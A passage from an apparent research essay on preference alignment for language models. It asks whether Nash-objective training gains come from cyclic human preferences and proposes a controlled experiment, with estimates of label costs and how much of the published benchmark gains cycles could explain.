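Similar problems arise with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. *Towards General Preference Alignment* applies the Nash objective to these models. Different starting points give different images whatever the training objective, so varied images alone do not show that the model has learned a Nash mixture. A test would need prompts that allow a few recognizable kinds of image, known majority preferences between those kinds, and a count of how often the trained model produces each.

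There is no reason to look for mixing in the Stackelberg method of Pásztor and colleagues, because the Leader gains nothing from it. A gain from the Follower's revisions could come from moving to the next response in a cycle, or simply from having a draft to correct. A useful control would be a model trained to revise drafts to raise a Bradley-Terry score, given the same number of attempts. If cycles matter, the Follower's advantage over that control should be larger on prompts where people's preferences are cyclic than on other prompts.

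### An experiment that could isolate cycles

The same idea applies to the Nash objective in general. If cycles explain its gains, the gains should be concentrated on prompts with cyclic preferences. Averages over a whole benchmark can't show whether they are.

1. Collect human labels on all three pairs from sets of three good responses to the same prompt, and divide the prompts into those with a cycle and those with a Condorcet winner.
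2. Train one policy for each cell of the grid, with the same labels, the same number of updates and fresh responses in every round. Refit the reward model as often as the general preference model. Swamy and colleagues found that performance fell consistently when they stopped updating the reward model partway through training.
3. Compare the policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model and at similar response lengths, because equal penalty weights do not mean equal freedom to change.
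4. Sample many responses per prompt from the final policy, and check whether their frequencies match the mixture that the human win rates imply.
5. Ask new people to judge the results, using a standard that does not favor the Nash objective by definition, such as how satisfied they are with the answer to their own question.

The key measure is the Nash policy's advantage on cyclic prompts minus its advantage on the others, because a better preference model or a more stable algorithm should help on both kinds of prompt. A small set of prompts with artificial labelers and known cycles, like Swamy and colleagues' three options, would show whether each algorithm can learn a mixture in a language model. Without that check, a null result could mean either that cycles don't matter or that training failed to find the Nash policy.

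Finding enough cyclic prompts is the expensive part. With one comparison per prompt, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 390 prompts of each kind. If 3% of prompts have a cycle among their best responses, researchers would have to screen about 13,000 prompts, which would take 585,000 labels at 15 per pair. As noted earlier, 15 labels per pair would detect 86% of real cycles but also find false cycles in 5% of prompts without one, so only about a third of the apparent cycles would be real. Collecting a second, independent batch of labels on the prompts with apparent cycles would raise that share to about 90%. Using a general preference model to choose which prompts to screen would reduce the cost if the model predicts cycles better than chance.

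The rate of cycles also limits how much of the published gains they could explain. If 3% of prompts were cyclic and the Nash objective raised the win rate on those prompts by ten points, the average over all prompts would rise by 0.3 points. Even turning every loss on those prompts into a win would add at most 3 points. HRC with DSPPO gained 5.9 points over Bradley-Terry on Arena-Hard, and GPRL gained 7.8 on AlpacaEval before the length correction. Either cycles are much more common among the responses these policies write, or most of the improvement came from something other than better handling of cyclic prompts.
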